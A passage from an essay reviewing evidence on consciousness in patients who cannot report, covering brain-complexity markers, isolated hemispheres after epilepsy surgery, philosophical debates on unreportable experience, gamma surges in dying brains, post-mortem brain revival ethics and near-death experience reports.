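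But the 94% comes from patients who gave some outward sign of awareness. To find out how often the index misses conscious people who give no sign, researchers would need a group of such people already known to be conscious, and there is no obvious way to assemble one. They can identify some with fMRI, but only those well enough to imagine playing tennis for several minutes. The conscious patients most likely to have a low index may also be the ones nobody can identify as conscious.

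### Checking a marker against reports

Researchers calibrate brain markers of experience against cases in which they already accept that experience is present or absent, and they rely on reports to identify those cases. They then apply the markers to people who cannot report. If a marker tracks the ability to report rather than experience, it could pass every calibration test and still be wrong about these people.

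Calibration is also weaker for the absence of experience than for its presence. A detailed description of a dream is good evidence that the sleeper had one, but a sleeper who reports nothing may have forgotten. If some of the people whom Casarotto and colleagues classed as unconscious had experiences they did not remember, the cut-off of 0.31 would separate people who could later report an experience from people who could not, including some who had one.

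Some evidence counts against this worry. The index was high during dreams and under ketamine, when people do not respond to their surroundings, so it does not simply measure responsiveness. It also gives similar results in sleep and under several drugs that act in different ways. But researchers know about the dreams and the ketamine experiences only because people described them afterwards. In every case they counted as conscious, the person could remember the experience and report it, at least later.

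### A living half-brain that cannot speak

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, has unintentionally created a much harder case. It is used in some children whose seizures start in one half of the brain and do not respond to drugs. Surgeons cut the connections between the diseased tissue and the rest of the nervous system, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The seizures can no longer spread, and many of the children go on to lead satisfying lives. The isolated tissue stays alive with almost no way to receive information or send it out.

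If this tissue has experiences of its own, the child cannot tell us, because the half of the brain that controls speech has no access to them. The philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini discussed this possibility in 2020 under the name "islands of awareness". A vegetative patient might recover and tell us what it was like, but we will never get such a report from the isolated half-brain.

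All three also worked on *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), which compared EEGs from ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons had isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. The EEG over the connected hemisphere looked like that of any waking child, but the EEG over the isolated cortex showed large slow waves, fewer than two per second, which were still there up to three years after the operation.

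The team measured the change with the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the strength of the EEG signal falls from slow frequencies to fast ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in the vegetative state. The isolated tissue had values between those for N2 and N3, the deeper stages of non-REM sleep, in 44 healthy children who had napped during an EEG. In nine of the ten children with isolated tissue, the value was outside the range for waking children.

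Slow waves are plausibly linked to a lack of experience. During each wave, neurons fall silent together, which interrupts the complex exchanges between brain regions that many researchers think experience requires. Sleepers who show this pattern are also more likely to say on waking that they experienced nothing. Colombo and colleagues therefore provisionally conclude that the isolated tissue has reduced awareness or none.

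Their caution is justified, because people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have prominent slow waves while awake and conscious. The waves in the isolated tissue were also smaller and longer than those of normal sleep. They lacked spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, produces during sleep. Cortex tends to fall into slow waves whenever it loses input from the structures beneath it, so the waves might mean that this tissue is unconscious or only that it is disconnected. Nobody has calibrated the spectral exponent on disconnected tissue.

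Brain scans have given a different impression. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) used fMRI in two children for *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, and a computer classifier matched the activity in the isolated half with that of minimally conscious patients. For *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied 26 people after the operation, but the isolated half was intact enough to analyse in only eight. The isolated halves still had a default-mode network, a set of regions that become active together when people daydream or remember, but activity in other regions fell much less clearly than normal when activity in the network rose.

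Bauer and colleagues describe the network as necessary for consciousness but not enough to prove it. It may not even be necessary, because people can have vivid experiences while psychedelic drugs disrupt it. It can also persist in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia. If the network is about as common without experience as with it, finding it in an isolated hemisphere is almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The slow waves are better evidence and favour absence, but not strongly enough to rule out something like a faint dream.

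Both teams suggest measuring the complexity index in isolated tissue. Colombo and colleagues also point out that surgeons sometimes leave the nerves from the nose connected, so researchers could see whether the isolated half reacts differently to familiar and unfamiliar smells. A high index together with a reaction to familiar smells would make an island of awareness much more believable, although the child still could not report it.

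### Experience that has no effect on anything

In 2011, the psychologist Michael Cohen and the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar operation as a thought experiment. Surgeons isolate the part of a man's brain that processes colour, but keep it working, and then show him a red apple. The area responds normally, but he says that he sees no colour, and he cannot use colour to recognise, remember or decide anything. Cohen and Dennett argued that no experiment could support or refute the claim that the isolated area contains an experience of red that he cannot access, because every experiment depends on some effect of the experience, such as a choice, a memory or a report. They concluded that science cannot test a theory that separates experience from all such functions.

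The philosopher Ned Block disagrees. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, from access consciousness, which is information that a person can use in reasoning, action and speech. *Illuminating consciousness* (Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues, 2026) explains that experiments based on reports may confuse the two. Block replies to critics like Cohen and Dennett that scientists often have good evidence for things they cannot observe. If the best theory of reportable experience identifies it with a certain kind of brain activity, and that activity also occurs where nobody can report it, we have some reason to think experience occurs there too.

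Block's favourite evidence is a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, who showed people three rows of four letters for a fraction of a second. They said they had seen all the letters, but could name only about four. When a tone played just after the letters vanished to indicate which row to name, they could name most of the letters in whichever row it indicated. Block thinks they briefly experienced nearly all twelve letters in detail, which is more than they could report. Critics reply that they experienced only a vague array of letters, and that the tone brought the details of one row into consciousness.

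Block is right that science can study things nobody has observed, such as the centre of the Earth. But his method requires a theory that identifies the brain activity behind experience, and every case that researchers use to build one involves people who had the experience and could also use it. The evidence so far does not show whether the brain activity goes with having the experience or with being able to use it.

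Cohen and Dennett's argument applies only to experiences that affect no function at all. Their view allows for experience that outsiders cannot detect, as long as it affects how the subject functions. The man in Liège whom doctors misdiagnosed for twenty years could understand, remember and want things, even though nobody else knew. An isolated hemisphere is much larger than a colour area, and it might attend to its own images or remember them without sending any signal out.

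Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, uses another thought experiment to argue that experience cannot be separated from the subject's own awareness of it. A machine puts you in agony for ten minutes but makes the agony seem delightful, both then and afterwards. Its other setting gives you pleasure that seems like agony. Shabasson bets that you would choose the first, and concludes that a pain that never seems painful to anyone explains nothing. He goes on to argue that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. Few philosophers accept that, but the thought experiment does make it hard to see what an unfelt agony would be. It gives no reason to doubt that a silent patient can be in agony and feel it.

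### Taking the report out of the experiment

Researchers have tried to separate experience from reporting by designing experiments in which nobody reports anything. Many of these experiments use binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different pattern and people usually experience one pattern for a few seconds and then the other, although nothing on the screen has changed. In older experiments, people pressed a button at each switch, so the brain recordings also included the activity involved in deciding to press it. If the two patterns drift in opposite directions, the eyes automatically follow whichever one the person is seeing, so researchers can track the switches from eye movements instead.

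According to Murray and colleagues, experiments tend to link experience with activity at the front of the brain when participants report what they experience, and at the back when they don't. This suggests that some of the frontal activity has more to do with reporting than with seeing. If so, a patient with a badly damaged frontal cortex might lose the ability to report before losing experience.

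People may still notice the switches and think about them without having to press a button, so removing the button does not remove everything that follows an experience. Kleiner and Hoel (2020) point out in *Falsification and consciousness* that researchers know what the eye movements mean only because they first compared them with reports. The experiments therefore depend on earlier reports even though they need none during the test, and their volunteers could have described what they saw at any time.

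### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel argue that the way researchers test theories of consciousness is itself flawed. In a typical test, they collect a set of data *o* that includes a brain recording and a report. The theory uses the recording to predict which experiences the person might be having, which Kleiner and Hoel write as *pred*(*o*). The experimenter uses the report to infer which experience the person actually had, *inf*(*o*). The theory fails the test if the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones:

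***inf*(*o*) ∉ *pred*(*o*)**

Suppose first that reports and internal workings are independent, so that one could change a system's internal workings at will without changing its reports. Take a system that says it sees red and for which the theory predicts an experience of red, and replace it with one that gives the same report but for whose internal workings the theory predicts no experience. Because the reports are the same, the experimenter must infer the same experience in both cases, which contradicts at least one of the predictions. If such a replacement is available for every possible report, either the theory is false or every inference from a report is wrong.

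Engineers can convert a computer network with feedback loops into one without loops that gives the same outputs. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another. It implies that the second network has no consciousness, although the first may have some, and that their outputs could not reveal this difference.

Suppose instead that a theory's predictions depend entirely on what the system can report, as they do if consciousness simply is whatever information is available for report. Predictions and reports can then never disagree, so no experiment could refute the theory. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) gives Dennett as an example, because he wrote that the availability of information throughout the brain is consciousness rather than a cause of it.

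Ganesh (2020) replies in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that no such replacements exist for a broad class of theories that define consciousness by what a system does. Hoel has since tried to extend the argument to such theories by replacing a system's program with the shortest one that gives the same outputs.

Whoever is right, it is unclear how much this matters for human patients. The two theorems deal with extremes, in which reports either don't constrain brain activity at all or fully determine it. Human brains seem to fall in between. The brain activity that lets someone describe a red apple overlaps with the activity researchers record, and nobody has found a person who talks normally about apples while their cortex responds as it would in deep sleep.

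Kleiner and Hoel reject the defence that researchers should test theories only on humans, because it would mean ignoring an animal that behaved as if it were in pain whenever a theory implied that it was not. They also think that researchers might be able to change the relevant activity in a human brain, for example with magnetic pulses, without changing the person's reports. The objection about animals is a good one against a theory that claims to cover every creature. But a doctor assessing a human patient needs only a theory that holds for humans, and can still count animal behaviour as evidence. The objection about changing a human brain is more serious, but researchers would have to show that they can do it.

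They also remark that experimenters cannot use a subject to refute a theory if they cannot infer anything about the subject's experience from reports or behaviour. This minor remark is more important for the question of death, because a theory can make a prediction about a dead brain but nobody can check it there. Any support for the prediction has to come from cases where a check is possible.

### Reaching past the tested cases

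Scientists regularly apply what they have learnt to cases they cannot check directly. Kleiner and Hoel compare consciousness with temperature. Physicists can test a theory of how temperature depends on the motion of particles by measuring the motion and, separately, measuring the temperature with a thermometer. No such separate instrument exists for experience, because the brain produces both the recording and the report.

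But people also had to extend temperature measurement beyond the range in which they first trusted thermometers. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer cannot measure lower temperatures. People measured those with other instruments, which agreed with mercury wherever both worked, and they had a theory of why these instruments should keep working in the cold. We can likewise ask whether a marker of experience agrees with other markers, and whether there is reason to think it still means the same thing in the new case.

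A high complexity index is fairly good evidence of consciousness in a vegetative patient, because the index works in patients with many kinds of injury and the patient still has a whole, though damaged, human brain. If the patient also imagines tennis on request, hardly any doubt remains. For an isolated hemisphere, the markers conflict, and the loss of input from the thalamus may have changed what slow waves mean, so inference to the best explanation gives only a tentative answer.

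A brain with no activity is further from the tested cases, because the unconscious people used to set the cut-off had active brains. They were asleep or under anaesthesia, and their complexity values were at least 0.12. Researchers set the index to 0 when a pulse produces no significant response. This happened in 13 of the 43 vegetative patients whom Casarotto and colleagues tested, most of whose brains had lost oxygen.

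In another respect a silent brain is an easier case than an isolated hemisphere, because the markers do not conflict. It has no slow waves to interpret and no default-mode network. A pulse triggers no activity that could spread through the brain, and no region sends signals back to another. Theories that differ on whether the front or the back of the brain matters all imply that this brain is producing no experience. Its index is also below the unconscious range, and so even further from waking values, so anyone who expects experience to reappear at zero has to explain why.

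Integrated information theory is a partial exception. Its supporters hold that silent neurons could contribute to experience if they are still able to fire, so an intact but nearly inactive cortex might have an experience with almost no content. This could apply in the minutes after a cardiac arrest, when the EEG can be flat while the neurons are still alive, but not after death, because dead neurons cannot fire.

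The case against experience is much stronger for a permanently silent brain than for an isolated hemisphere, even though nobody can check either by asking. But all these markers measure brain activity, so the case covers only experience that the brain produces. A theory on which experience can continue without a brain would also predict readings of zero on all of them after death.

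## Recordings from dying and revived brains

A permanently silent brain shows none of the markers of experience, but a brain takes time to fall silent. Researchers have recorded this process in rats and in a small number of hospital patients. Some recordings contain a burst of fast, organised activity around the time the heart stops, which several researchers have suggested could be the basis of an experience in the dying brain.

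### How the brain goes quiet

*Surge of neurophysiological activity in the dying brain* (Greyson, Kelly and Dunseath, 2013) reports that after an abrupt cardiac arrest, the EEG starts to slow and weaken after an average of 6.5 seconds and is flat within 10 to 20 seconds. At this point the neurons have stopped signalling but have not yet run out of energy. *Neuro-functional modeling of near-death experiences in contexts of altered states of consciousness* describes recordings from inside the brains of dying patients. As oxygen fell, neurons throughout the brain became harder to excite and went quiet for two or three minutes, which may save energy and protect the cells. A wave of depolarisation, in which neurons lose their electrical charge, began only after this and spread from neighbour to neighbour for about ten minutes. Toxic damage starts with this wave, and a very slow negative voltage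 follows as the cells die.

A flat EEG can miss brain activity because the skull and scalp weaken signals before they reach the electrodes, and a small or deep source may not register. Most theories link experience to exchanges between large areas of cortex, and scalp electrodes are fairly good at detecting these exchanges. A flat trace is therefore good evidence that they have stopped, but weaker evidence that no small region is still active. This evidence covers only the time of the recording, since activity can return. Chest compressions can restore some blood flow, and Scientific American reports that near-normal brain waves returned in about 40% of the monitored patients in one resuscitation trial.

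### Nine rats

In 2007, the neuroscientist Jimo Borjigin was recording the brains of rats that had had strokes when three of them died overnight. The next day she found several peaks of strong activity just after the point of death (Yong 2013, *In Dying Brains, Signs of Heightened Consciousness*). To investigate, her laboratory at the University of Michigan implanted electrodes in nine rats, anaesthetised them, and killed them with either a heart-stopping injection or carbon dioxide (Borjigin, Lee and colleagues 2013, *Surge of neurophysiological coherence and connectivity in the dying brain*).

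Most of the rats' brain waves faded after their hearts stopped. But gamma waves, fast rhythms that many researchers associate with attention and perception, briefly grew stronger in all nine rats. The burst began about 10 seconds after the heart stopped, lasted up to 20 seconds and was strongest at around 40 cycles per second. These waves were about twice as synchronised across the brain as when the rats were awake or anaesthetised, and the connections between the front and back of the brain were five to eight times as strong. Borjigin's team concluded that the dying brain can "generate neural correlates of heightened conscious processing".

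Greyson, Kelly and Dunseath objected that nobody can know what the rats were experiencing, if anything, and that the burst contained only a tiny fraction of the electrical power present before the heart stopped. Borjigin replied that total power is the wrong measure, and that the strength and coordination of the gamma waves matter more. Deep sleep supports her point about total power, since its large slow waves contain plenty of it. But stronger coordination does not always mean more experience, because a generalised seizure synchronises much of the brain and usually abolishes consciousness.

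Another reason for doubt is that the absolute power of the rats' gamma waves hardly differed between waking and anaesthesia, as Shaw (2024) points out in *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*. If gamma power does not distinguish these two states, it is a poor guide to whether the dying rats were conscious. However, the anaesthetic included ketamine, which can leave people dreaming vividly, so the anaesthetised rats may not have been fully unconscious.

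Critics also asked why every rat had the burst when only 10 to 20% of people who survive a cardiac arrest report a near-death experience. The cardiologist Sam Parnia suggested that the burst might simply result from calcium flooding into cells that have lost their blood supply. Borjigin replied that patients differ from one another far more than laboratory rats do, and that many may forget the experience. Forgetting on that scale is plausible, since few surgical patients remember squeezing a hand. But if most people who have the experience forget it, a low rate of reports is not evidence against the theory, which makes the theory harder to test.

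### An 87-year-old man

The first full EEG of a human death in intensive care was recorded by accident. Vicente, Rizzuto and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain*, describe an 87-year-old man who had bleeding on both sides of his brain after a fall. Surgeons removed the larger clot, but two days later he got worse, and his doctors attached an EEG to look for seizures. It recorded at least 12. Brain activity then collapsed on the left side, and later on both sides. About half a minute after that, his heart stopped, and the doctors did not try to revive him because he had a do-not-resuscitate order.

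The team compared 30-second stretches of the recording:

| Activity | Between the last seizure and the collapse | Last 30 seconds before the arrest | 90–120 seconds after the arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves (delta), in μV² | 3.07 | 1.97 | 0.84 |
| Slower gamma, in μV² | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Faster gamma, in μV² | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Slower gamma, share of total power | 1.4% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
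| Faster gamma, share of total power | 0.9% | 8.4% | 2.3% |

His gamma waves grew stronger before his heart stopped, whereas the rats' grew stronger afterwards. After the arrest, his were weaker than at any earlier stage. They made up a larger share of total brain-wave activity than in the first stretch of the recording only because the slower waves had faded even more. The time of the arrest is also uncertain. Greyson noted in a later commentary that the heart was still producing electrical signals after the team judged that it had stopped.

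Vicente and colleagues speculated that the activity might support a last "recall of life", because gamma waves that rise and fall in time with slower alpha waves also occur when healthy people remember things. But this patient showed the same pattern throughout the recording, and it was strongest several minutes before the arrest, so it can hardly be specific to his last moments. The team also listed many other possible causes, including his swollen, injured brain, the series of seizures he had just had, his large doses of anticonvulsants, and rising carbon dioxide, which can strengthen gamma waves. They had no earlier recording of his normal brain activity for comparison.

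### Four patients taken off ventilators

Borjigin's laboratory then looked for the same burst in patients who had died in the University of Michigan's neurological intensive care unit. *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* (Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues, 2023) describes four who were wearing EEG electrodes when doctors withdrew their ventilators. All four were deeply comatose, three after a cardiac arrest and one after a brain haemorrhage.

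In two of the four patients, gamma activity rose within seconds of the ventilator's removal, while their hearts were still beating and had sped up. In some areas it was up to 391 times as strong as before, but parts of the cortex had been nearly silent, so even a modest signal would be a huge relative increase. The other two patients had neither a gamma surge nor a rise in heart rate, and the team suspects that their nervous systems were too badly damaged to respond to the lack of oxygen.

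The location of the surge is the best reason to connect it with experience. Activity became more coordinated where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, towards the back of the brain. Some researchers call this area a "hot zone" for consciousness. In an earlier study, fast activity there predicted what healthy sleepers said they had been dreaming about.

Xu and colleagues checked several other explanations:

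- **Seizures.** One of the two patients had had seizures during her pregnancies, and the other had a prolonged seizure the day before her final cardiac arrest. A specialist found no seizures in their last hours, but scalp electrodes could have missed one in a small or deep area. Seizure-like activity is common in such patients, appearing in about a third of people after a cardiac arrest, according to *What happens in the brain when we die?*
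- **Movement.** Removing the breathing tube disturbed the recording of the first patient, so the team may have overestimated her surge. This could not explain the second patient's.
- **Muscle activity.** Software identified muscle signals at two of the second patient's electrodes. Removing them made her surge smaller but did not eliminate it, and the increased coordination at the back of her brain remained.

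These checks make it likely that at least some of the surge came from the brain, but they cannot show whether the patients experienced anything. The researchers acknowledge this and accept that the surge may be "epiphenomenal or pathological", meaning a by-product of dying that has nothing to do with experience.

### From a surge to an experience

Bursts like these are probably not rare. Shaw describes two earlier studies in which a team led by Lakhmir Chawla used monitors that measure the depth of anaesthesia. All seven patients in the first study had a spike in activity around the time they died. In the second study, of 35 patients, almost half of those who were not already brain-dead had a spike, but none of the brain-dead patients did. This difference suggests that the spikes were not just interference from hospital equipment. It is weaker evidence against muscle activity, which would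 also be absent in brain-dead patients because a dead brain cannot tense the scalp muscles.

Muscle activity heavily contaminates scalp recordings of gamma waves. When researchers paralysed two volunteers, the recorded gamma power fell to between a tenth and a two-hundredth of its previous level. Shaw nevertheless thinks the surges at death come from the brain, because the patients were motionless. He proposes that they start in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and that the signal passes through the tissue above it. If he is right, the cortex itself might be doing very little. Electrodes placed deep in the brain could test this proposal.

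Even genuine gamma waves in the cortex do not require consciousness. Researchers have recorded bursts of them in the visual cortex of anaesthetised monkeys shown moving stripes. The timing of the bursts could not be told apart from random noise. This makes it less likely that gamma waves act as a clock that binds perceptions together, as many researchers had thought.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested another test, using drugs that produce experiences very like near-death experiences. If gamma waves underlie near-death experiences, they should also appear in people who take these drugs. Shaw reports that the psychedelic DMT mainly strengthens slow waves, and he counts this against the gamma theory. But he also cites analyses that found increased gamma activity under DMT and ketamine, so the test remains inconclusive.

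If a brain short of oxygen produces a surge with or without experience, the likelihood ratio is 1. This is plausible, since all nine rats had a surge. If surges mostly accompany experience, as fast activity in the hot zone seems to in sleepers, the ratio could be well above 1. But the sleepers had healthy brains and described their dreams after waking, while the Michigan patients had devastating injuries and never woke. There is little reason to assume that the marker means the same thing in both groups.

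People who otherwise disagree accept that nobody has matched any report of an experience to these recordings. Angeli-Faez (2025), who is open to the idea that consciousness can persist without the brain, raises this objection in *Near death experience during cardiac arrest and consciousness beyond the brain*. George Mashour, who worked on both Michigan studies, said much the same about the rats. The objection weakens the case that surges produce near-death experiences, but it does not support the alternative that something other than the brain produces them. Nobody has matched a report to a recording of a brain that was verifiably silent at the time either.

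### Patients who come back

To find out what a surge means, researchers need recordings from people who survive and can say whether they experienced anything. Charlotte Martial, a neuroscientist at the University of Liège, has been collecting them. Her team waited in a hospital's resuscitation room for two years and attached an EEG to patients as soon as they arrived. In Nautilus' *The New Science of the Near-Death Experience* in April 2026, she said the team had followed 180 patients, 12 of whom had near-death experiences. Her project summary for the Bial Foundation gives a total of 201 patients who appeared unconscious. She told Nautilus that the results were preliminary and unpublished, so it is still unclear what the 12 recordings contain.

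Suppose, as an invented result, that 6 of the 12 patients who reported a near-death experience had a gamma surge, compared with 17 of the other 168. The surge would be about five times as common among patients who reported a near-death experience. Without EEG data, a patient from this group has about a 7% chance of reporting one. For a patient with a surge, the chance would be 6 in 23, or 26%. Such a result would give the first real estimate of how much a surge should change our minds, though a patient with a surge would still most likely have no near-death experience to report.

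Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation. A patient might have had the experience in the ambulance, before the recording began. Some of the 168 may have had one and forgotten it, which would make the surge look less informative than it is. Patients can also lose consciousness for different reasons. Scientific American's *Lifting the Veil on Near-Death Experiences* describes a man who was fitted with electrodes and later anaesthetised so that doctors could shock his heart back into rhythm. The anaesthetic might explain anything he remembered from that time.

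Fainting gives researchers better control over timing. In the University of Liège's *Publication in NeuroImage*, Martial's group describes making healthy volunteers faint by briefly depriving their brains of oxygen. Some felt euphoric, saw scenes from their past or seemed to enter another world, and features of their EEGs predicted how intense these experiences were. This is good evidence that a brain short of oxygen can produce such experiences within seconds. Martial advises caution in interpreting the results, and a healthy person who faints is very different from a comatose patient with a damaged brain.

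Recordings from survivors could eventually show how the surge relates to experience in people who nearly die. Applying that result to people who do die is harder to defend as brain damage increases, but it requires much less extrapolation than applying results from healthy sleepers.

### Pig brains after slaughter

In 2019, Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues partly reversed the process in the brains of slaughtered pigs. Four hours after death, they connected the brains to BrainEx, a system of pumps that circulated an oxygen-carrying fluid through the blood vessels for six hours. Cells started using energy again, blood vessels responded to stimulation, and fewer cells died than would have without the treatment. Neurons in samples the team removed could still fire.

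The pig brains did not resume the coordinated, brain-wide activity associated with consciousness. The researchers had taken precautions against such activity, monitored the surface of each brain for it and kept anaesthetics ready in case it appeared. Its absence is good evidence that the brains had no experience during those six hours. But it is weak evidence about whether they could have had any, because the researchers were trying to prevent the activity that would have suggested it.

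The experiment makes it harder to say when a brain's loss of function becomes irreversible. Some cells could still recover after hours, whereas doctors expect a whole human brain to be beyond normal recovery within minutes. This does not mean that the pigs might have been experiencing something in the meantime. Even under integrated information theory, silent neurons contribute to experience only if they are able to fire, and these neurons had no fuel to do so until the pumps supplied it.

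### What to assume when nobody can tell

Researchers might one day try this with human brains. Long and Resnik (2025), in *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, worry that they could then make a brain suffer without knowing it. A revived brain is a stronger candidate for consciousness than a clump of neurons grown in a laboratory, because it was conscious before and still has the same structure. It would have no sensory input and no way to communicate, much like the isolated half-brains left by epilepsy surgery.

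Long and Resnik largely accept that a brain without electrical activity is not conscious, but point out that doctors have misjudged living patients many times. They also give some weight to more speculative ideas, such as the proposal by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff that consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. Ordinary electrodes would not detect these effects.

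Long and Resnik recommend a weak version of the precautionary principle, which tells people to take reasonable measures against serious and plausible harms even without proof. They prefer it to two alternatives. Maximin, the rule of choosing whichever option has the least bad worst outcome, would ban the research, since nobody can completely exclude suffering. Expected utility theory multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, and they think nobody can give a sensible probability for theories like Penrose and Hameroff's. Their own approach would let the research continue with safeguards:

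- Researchers would give anaesthetics throughout the experiment instead of just keeping them ready.
- Surgeons would make a small lesion in the cingulate cortex, which reduces the distress that pain causes. Long and Resnik consider this the minimum.
- Researchers might also give opioids in short experiments, in case the brain felt bored or lonely.

Critics of the principle say it is just ordinary cost-benefit analysis under another name. They are at least partly right, because deciding which measures are proportionate requires some idea of how likely the harm is. But a rough ranking of likelihood may be enough. Long and Resnik want more caution for brains whose neurons are signalling to one another than for brains whose cells are only using energy.

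A bigger difficulty is that the safeguards might not work. Doctors know that anaesthetics and cingulate lesions help because they have seen what these do to working brains and heard what patients said afterwards. If a brain could suffer with no activity at all, there would be little reason to expect a treatment that alters activity to relieve it. Penrose and Hameroff's theory is an exception, since it holds that anaesthetics disrupt the quantum effects themselves. The safeguards make more sense if activity returns unnoticed. Even then they could do harm, because opioids can cause nausea that the brain would have no way to report.

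We can take precautions against suffering without believing that it is occurring. A 1% chance that someone is in agony is a very good reason to give them a cheap, safe painkiller, even though they are probably not in agony. When experience can be neither confirmed nor excluded, we can roughly estimate how likely it is, instead of assuming that it is present or absent, and then consider how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

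The Michigan recordings are a modest reason to take seriously the possibility that a comatose patient coming off a ventilator has experiences, and pain relief has little downside. The nurse who told a family that their relative felt nothing could have said that the patient showed no sign of distress, and that the doctors had given her something in case she felt any. The same reasoning doesn't support giving morphine to a body in a mortuary a few hours later. Nobody can prove that the body feels nothing, but its brain has no blood flow or activity, and there is no reason to think morphine would reach it or help.

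## Near-death reports as testimony

In 2012, three days after giving birth, a 37-year-old nurse named Miasha Gilliam-El blacked out in hospital with heart failure. She says she looked down on the staff as they pressed on her chest, and saw her heart trace go flat. She says she then walked through a peaceful tunnel, holding someone's hand and hearing the twenty-third psalm, until a powerful voice told her "not yet". *When patients see the line between life and death* (Johnson, 2026) describes her case and scientists' disagreement over similar ones.

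Gilliam-El knows better than anyone what her experience was like, but she is a less reliable witness to when it happened, what her brain was doing at the time, and how she came to know what the staff did. Arguments from near-death experiences to life after death depend on all three of these points.

### What people describe, and how often

Most researchers identify near-death experiences with a questionnaire that Bruce Greyson, a psychiatrist at the University of Virginia, published in 1983. Karo (2026), in *Another Day at the Office?*, lists its 16 features in four groups:

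- **Cognitive:** an altered sense of time, faster thoughts, a review of one's life, sudden understanding.
- **Affective:** peace, joy, a feeling of unity with the universe, a surrounding light.
- **Paranormal:** leaving the body, unusually vivid senses, extrasensory perception, visions of the future.
- **Transcendental:** another world, a mystical being, dead relatives or friends, a point of no return.

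Each feature scores 0, 1 or 2, and a total of at least 7 out of 32 counts as a near-death experience. Someone can therefore qualify with intense peace, joy, light and a slowing of time, without leaving their body or meeting anyone. Not all the experiences are pleasant. Some people find the tunnel and the light terrifying, some see hell, and a few describe being alone in an endless void.

Prospective studies give the best estimates of frequency, because researchers approach every eligible survivor instead of waiting for people to come forward. *Near-death experience in survivors of cardiac arrest* (van Lommel, van Wees and colleagues, 2001) reports that 62 of 344 resuscitated patients in the Netherlands (18%) described an experience. Other summaries of the study give 12%, because they count only the 41 patients with deeper experiences. The British and American figures below come from *Incidence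 and Correlates of NDEs in cardiac care unit* (Greyson, 2003), and the last three from later reviews.

| Survivors of | Proportion reporting a near-death experience |
|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest, Netherlands | 18%, or 12% for deeper experiences |
| Cardiac arrest, Britain | 11% of 63 |
| Cardiac arrest, United States | 23% of 30 |
| Attempted suicide | 26% |
| A long stay in intensive care | 15% |
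| Traumatic brain injury | 3% |

The American figure represents only seven people. All these rates also leave out everyone who died or was too ill to interview, so they are weak evidence of how common such experiences are among the dying.

### From a report to life after death

People who treat these reports as evidence of survival usually reason in four steps:

1. The person really had the experience.
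2. They had it while their brain was not working.
3. During it, they perceived real events by no ordinary means.
4. So experience can outlast death.

Someone can accept the first step and reject the rest, as Kayış does in treating these experiences as a failing brain's last dream.

### Did they have the experience?

People can build up a memory after the event, and this is a better reason to doubt near-death reports than lying, which few researchers think is common. Starr (2026), in *Decades of Research Suggest Near-Death Experiences Can Leave Eerie Memories*, reviews several studies of this possibility. In one, 72 people who had filled in a questionnaire in the 1980s gave much the same answers two decades later, so their accounts had not become more elaborate over that time. But the study could not have detected any memories that changed a good deal in the first weeks and then settled.

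In 2013, a team at the University of Liège asked eight people to compare their near-death memories with other memories, including emotionally important ones. The participants rated their near-death memories as richer in detail than memories of real or imagined events. They had not gone over the near-death memories significantly more often, though a study of eight people could easily miss a difference. In 2017, Lauren Moore and Greyson found the same richness of detail in the near-death memories of 122 people. In 2020, Helena Cassol and colleagues counted the details in 25 people's accounts and found nearly three times as many in the near-death accounts as in accounts of ordinary events or of hearing momentous news.

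These results make pure invention unlikely, because imagined events usually leave less detailed memories. But a vivid memory can be wrong. *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences* (Martial, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which coma survivors who reported near-death experiences were more prone than other coma survivors to remember things that had not happened. They were also worse at telling whether a memory came from the world or from their own mind. This is a reason not to trust their conviction that the place they visited was real, though it is little evidence against their having had an experience.

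A brain regaining consciousness might form a memory of an experience that never took place, as the cassette theory proposes for dreams. Lucid dreamers have been able to signal while dreaming, but nobody has sent such a signal during a near-death experience.

Culture also affects what people say. Pehlivanova and Greyson (2025), in *Near-Death Experiences*, argue that the experiences share common features around the world, but note that the religious figures in Iranian accounts are more likely to be Shia imams. Believers in survival can explain this by saying that people everywhere meet the same beings and recognise them in familiar terms, while sceptics can say that similar brains produce similar experiences and fill in the details from memory. Karo adds that the experiences often conflict with the person's prior beliefs, but people also dream about things they do not believe in.

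So the first step is fairly secure if it means only that most of these people experienced something, but less secure if it means that their experience was as they now describe it.

### When did it happen?

Suppose a man's heart stops for four minutes and he later describes a tunnel and a light. He may have experienced them in the seconds before he lost consciousness, during chest compressions that pushed some blood to his brain, or as he came round. Only an experience during the silent period would support the second step. The man cannot tell us when it happened, because he had no clock and a few seconds may have felt like hours.

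Karo points out that, according to neuroscientists, nobody should be conscious once the EEG is flat, and thinks near-death experiences show that some people are. This argument assumes that the experiences happened while the EEG was flat. Some patients probably had a flat EEG and later described an experience, but we don't know that the two coincided. Karo also repeats resuscitation researcher Sam Parnia's question of how a brain without fuel could drive the activity that sometimes returns during resuscitation. Part of the answer is that chest compressions supply the brain with a little blood.

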